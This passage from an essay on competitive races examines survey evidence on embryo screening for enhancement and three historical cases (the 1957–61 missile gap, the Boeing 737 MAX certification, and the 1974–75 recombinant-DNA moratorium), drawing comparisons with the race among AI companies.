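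What each respondent heard was chosen at random, so this is better evidence of social pressure than an ordinary poll. It does not show that people feared being outcompeted, since they may have taken other people's choices as a sign that the service was safe or respectable. But a place at a top college is a positional good, so if every family used the service, children's chances of getting in would not improve on average.

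People approve of preventing disease much more than of enhancement. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 72 per cent of Americans thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth, but only 19 per cent thought it appropriate to do so to make the baby more intelligent. Furrer and colleagues (2024) found a similar difference for screening. About three-quarters of respondents approved of it for physical health conditions, and about a third for behavioural traits.

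People can approve of a technology without wanting to use it themselves. In another Pew survey, published in 2022, 48 per cent said they would probably or definitely want gene editing that greatly reduced their own baby's risk of serious disease, and 49 per cent said they would not. If its use became widespread, 73 per cent expected most parents to feel pressure to use it. Many people therefore expect pressure that could override their own preferences, though they may be wrong about how other parents would behave.

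Respondents in all these surveys were making hypothetical choices. Real parents would have to pay, and those who could conceive without help would have to go through IVF first, which is expensive and physically demanding. So actual demand for enhancement is probably well below 38 per cent for now.

Some companies already sell embryo screening for non-medical traits. Nucleus Genomics charges $5,999 for screening that covers intelligence as well as disease, and Thiel and other technology investors have funded such companies. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* objects that the service does not "optimize" anything, since it only helps parents choose among embryos they already have, and that the science does not support its claims about IQ. Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would gain about 2.5 IQ points on average. Better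 predictors could raise that figure.

Screening creates no new mutations, so it avoids the main safety objection to editing. Federal law also does not limit the traits that American parents may select for. If parents begin to enhance their children to keep up with others, they will probably start with screening, which they can already buy.

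## What earlier races and pauses show

The companies developing AI and human enhancement are still racing, so nobody knows how those races will end. Three earlier cases have known outcomes. Two governments competed to build missiles, two manufacturers competed to sell airliners, and biologists competed to make discoveries but agreed to wait.

| | Missile gap, 1957–61 | Boeing 737 MAX, 2011–19 | Recombinant-DNA pause, 1974–75 |
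|---|---|---|---|
| **The prize** | Military and political power | Airliner sales | Discoveries and reputation |
| **What rivals knew** | Americans knew little about Soviet missiles | Each company knew the other's aircraft and orders | Scientists published their methods |
| **Who bore the risk** | People in both countries and their neighbours | Passengers and crews | Laboratory staff, then the public |
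| **What happened to safeguards** | Arsenals grew without an agreed limit | Boeing cut tests and avoided pilot training | Scientists agreed on new ones |
| **What ended the pressure** | Satellites disproved the gap, but building continued | Two crashes and a grounding | Rules that let most work resume |

### A Soviet lead that did not exist

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a large and growing Soviet lead in ICBMs. Such a lead would have been dangerous, because American bombers and missiles stood on unprotected bases where a surprise attack might have destroyed them.

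According to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), American intelligence agencies estimated in December 1957 that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. They later lowered their forecasts, but not nearly enough. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975) compares a February 1960 forecast with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have.

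| | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The agencies had almost no sources inside the Soviet missile programme, and when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted in 1959 of mass-producing ICBMs, CIA analysts accepted it as fact. A panel of experts had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests by July 1959 but counted only 15 by August, and it concluded that the Soviets were not running a crash programme. The analysts knew that testing was slow, but they still assumed that a missile in testing would soon be in service.

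In February 1960 a CIA branch chief reported that the United States had not identified any Soviet ICBM launch sites. Analysts reasoned that there could still be missiles they had not detected. That was fair, since they could not see most of the Soviet Union, but it also meant that failing to find missiles gave them little reason to lower their forecast of Soviet missile numbers.

Self-interest explains some of the disagreement between agencies. Bird and Bird note in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the armed services believed these forecasts would affect their shares of the defence budget. In a 1960 estimate, the Air Force expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. But even 50 was more than ten times the true figure, so the services' ignorance mattered too. British analysts with much the same raw intelligence came closer to the truth about ICBMs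 because they started from different assumptions.

The fear affected both weapons programmes and electoral politics. Bird and Bird report that after the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. The gap became a major issue in the 1960 presidential election, which John F. Kennedy won. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, recalled in the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that within three or four weeks of taking office, he found that the gap was in America's favour. He remembered the United States having about 6,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union having 300.

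The discovery was probably less sudden than he remembered. In mid-February 1961 the CIA was still drafting a briefing for Congress in which it admitted not knowing how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had. The official estimate did not fall to between 10 and 25 launchers until September. By then the agencies had identified Soviet launch complexes for the first time, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961).

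The new Corona satellites did the most to correct the mistake. In August 1960, the first fully successful one took more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights combined. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

Better information about current Soviet forces did not stop the American build-up. McNamara recommended 1,000 Minuteman missiles, fewer than the 3,000 the Air Force wanted but far more than the 400 or so that he recalled a White House adviser, Carl Kaysen, considering enough. Because the missiles would take five to seven years to arrive, McNamara planned for the "most probable worst case" of what the Soviets might build by then. According to his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), the United States then had 1,000 Minuteman launchers on land and 656 Polaris launchers on submarines. Models of how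 information about rivals affects a race mostly concern what the rivals can do now, and McNamara still had to guess what the Soviets would build after that estimate was corrected.

The original mistake does not explain all these missiles, because the United States would have built some anyway and Congress kept pressing McNamara to buy more after the gap had disappeared. It is clearer that the arsenal made a crisis more dangerous. McNamara thought that Soviet leaders who faced 20 American warheads for each of their own, and whose missiles were unprotected, would be tempted to fire first. American war plans would also have caused immense damage in countries around the Soviet Union, because bombers had to destroy the air defences on their route.

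### The 737 MAX

Airbus's lead over Boeing in 2011, by contrast, was real and public. In December 2010, Airbus had launched the A320neo, a version of its single-aisle airliner with engines that were expected to use up to 15 per cent less fuel. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how Boeing responded.

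In January 2011 the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that it was hard to make a business case for putting new engines on the 737. He expected Boeing to design a new aircraft instead. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, reportedly warned that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. By August Boeing had launched a 737 with new engines, later called the MAX. An industry analyst estimated that this option would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

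The new engines were larger, so Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wings, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. In October 2018, a faulty reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, which crashed off Indonesia and killed all 189 people on board. In March 2019, the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people.

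The committee found many signs that money and the schedule had influenced decisions about safety:

- In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from tests that check whether changes to the aircraft's electronics have broken something that used to work.
- Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if regulators required pilots to train in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more.
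- In 2013 employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact".
- Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room.

Boeing also had a warning in November 2012, when one of its own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken activation of MCAS in a simulator test and called the result "catastrophic". Federal regulators assumed in their guidance that pilots would react within four seconds. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees check designs on its behalf, and at least four of them knew about this result. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents in this role said they perceived "undue pressure".

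Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. Between the two crashes, an FAA review found no violations, though it noted questionable assumptions about how quickly pilots would react. Boeing said it had not been required to give the FAA the documents recording the simulator result. The MAX programme's former manager called the clock an "excitement generator", but accepted that it also reminded staff of the schedule. The committee responded that the rules were inadequate if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months.

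Democratic staff wrote the report, and according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, Republicans on the committee called it "partisan". But its strongest evidence comes from Boeing's own emails, contracts and test records.

The report shows convincingly that Airbus influenced Boeing's choice of aircraft, because Boeing reversed its position within months. Airbus's contribution to the later failures is less clear. Boeing was also losing money on its 787 and spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks between 2013 and 2019. Airbus faced the same competition, and the A320neo had suffered no comparable disaster when the committee reported.

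### Why the market did not protect passengers

Aviation should be an industry where competition makes products safer, because passengers avoid airlines they consider dangerous and a crash can ruin a manufacturer's reputation. By January 2020, Boeing put the cost of the two 737 MAX crashes at nearly $19 billion. The discount it would have owed Southwest if the plane had required simulator training was worth at most about $400 million. If that training would have prevented the crashes, paying the discount would have been cheaper on average as long as the chance of such a disaster was above about 2.1 per cent. This calculation leaves out the people killed and any sales Boeing might have lost to Airbus by requiring the training.

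But markets reward the safety that buyers can see. Before ordering, an airline could compare the fuel and training costs of the two manufacturers' aircraft, but it could not judge MCAS, because Boeing, with the FAA's approval, had removed references to the software from the pilots' manual. Governments had also certified both manufacturers' aircraft, so airlines had little reason to ask which was safer. Southwest's contract even rewarded Boeing for avoiding pilot training.

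Investors did not see the danger either, even after the Lion Air crash. Boeing's shares rose from $383 three weeks before that crash to $440 nine days before the second. Investigators were still working, and some people blamed the airline's pilots and maintenance. Investors can punish a manufacturer only once people know what went wrong, and in this case that took a second crash, which killed another 157 people.

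A company may have strong reasons to avoid a disaster while the person making the decision has neither the information nor much incentive to prevent it. Boeing gave the chief project engineer restricted stock options after the first flight to thank him for keeping to the schedule. He told the committee that when he approved a more powerful version of MCAS in 2016, he did not know that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

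Regulators ended the pressure on Boeing to keep the MAX flying by grounding the plane. China, the European Union and Canada did so before the FAA. Boeing then redesigned MCAS to use two sensors and recommended simulator training, which it had tried to avoid from the start because of the expense.

### Biologists who agreed to wait

In 1973 the biologists Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed how to join DNA from different organisms and copy this "recombinant DNA" inside bacteria. Researchers usually used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and some feared that a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread.

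In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. No law backed the request, but no one is known to have broken the moratorium.

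The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 roughly 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace it. Watson had changed his mind and wanted to drop the restrictions. Lawyers warned the scientists that anyone hurt in an accident could sue them. Most participants finally agreed to resume the research with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment, but to keep the most dangerous experiments off limits.

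The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these principles into detailed rules in June 1976. The rules set four levels of laboratory containment. For riskier work, they also required weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

The biologists competed with one another, and Berg later won a Nobel Prize for his work on recombinant DNA. But few laboratories had the skills and materials for these experiments, and many of their leaders knew one another. Cohen supplied other laboratories with a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria, on condition that they not use it for certain risky experiments. Cheating would also have brought little reward, because biologists get credit for a discovery by publishing it, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed that they had broken the rules.

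Public funding also helped, because a scientist who ignored the request might have lost the next grant. The NIH rules applied to institutions that took its money, not to private companies. That gap mattered little in 1974, because Genentech, the company Boyer co-founded to sell products of the new technique, did not exist until 1976. Biologists who waited had no investors to satisfy and could work on other experiments, whereas the AI companies that endorsed a slowdown in 2026 had products to sell and computing power to pay for.

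The rules came under more strain once there was money to be made. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, trying to copy the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. The following year a Harvard team flew to a military laboratory in England because the rules required a high level of containment for work with the human gene. Genentech avoided that requirement by building the gene from chemicals, and it won the race to make human insulin in bacteria. The rules influenced who won, and competitors mostly obeyed them even when they were in a hurry.

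NIH soon began to relax the rules as evidence of safety accumulated. The moratorium may therefore have prevented no accidents, and Watson came to regret signing the letter. Still, the moratorium is evidence that competitors can hold back when they think a danger might be real.

### Cases that nobody records

The House committee obtained an estimated 600,000 pages about the MAX, but nobody collects such files on an aircraft that flies safely for 30 years, even though its managers may also have had a countdown clock. Without similar surveys at other manufacturers, it is unclear whether it is unusual for 39 per cent of employees to perceive undue pressure.

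Selective records can make haste look dangerous even when it is harmless. Suppose companies hurry 200 projects and take their time over 100, and 5 per cent of each group end in disaster. Historians who study all 15 disasters will find that ten of the projects were hurried, although hurrying did not raise the risk. If they also study ten of the 190 hurried projects that went well, half of the hurried projects they study will have ended in disaster, when the true rate is one in 20.

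Restraint can go unrecorded too, as when a company quietly drops a dangerous product or a government keeps a cancelled weapon secret. Asilomar is famous partly because the scientists publicised what they were doing and invited journalists. Other groups may have held back, or tried and failed to agree on a pause, without the public hearing of it.

Three cases can disprove claims that something always happens, but they cannot show how often races lead to disaster or how often competitors manage to pause. The missile gap shows that a race does not require a rival who is really ahead, and the 737 MAX shows that customers who value safety do not always get it. Asilomar shows that competitors sometimes wait even when no law forces them to.

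It is harder to say why the biologists succeeded where Boeing and the two governments failed, because they differed in so many ways. The insulin race is a closer comparison, since it involved the same science and some of the same people only a few years later. Compliance became harder as the commercial stakes rose, which suggests that money mattered. But by then more laboratories had also learned the technique, and fear of it was fading.
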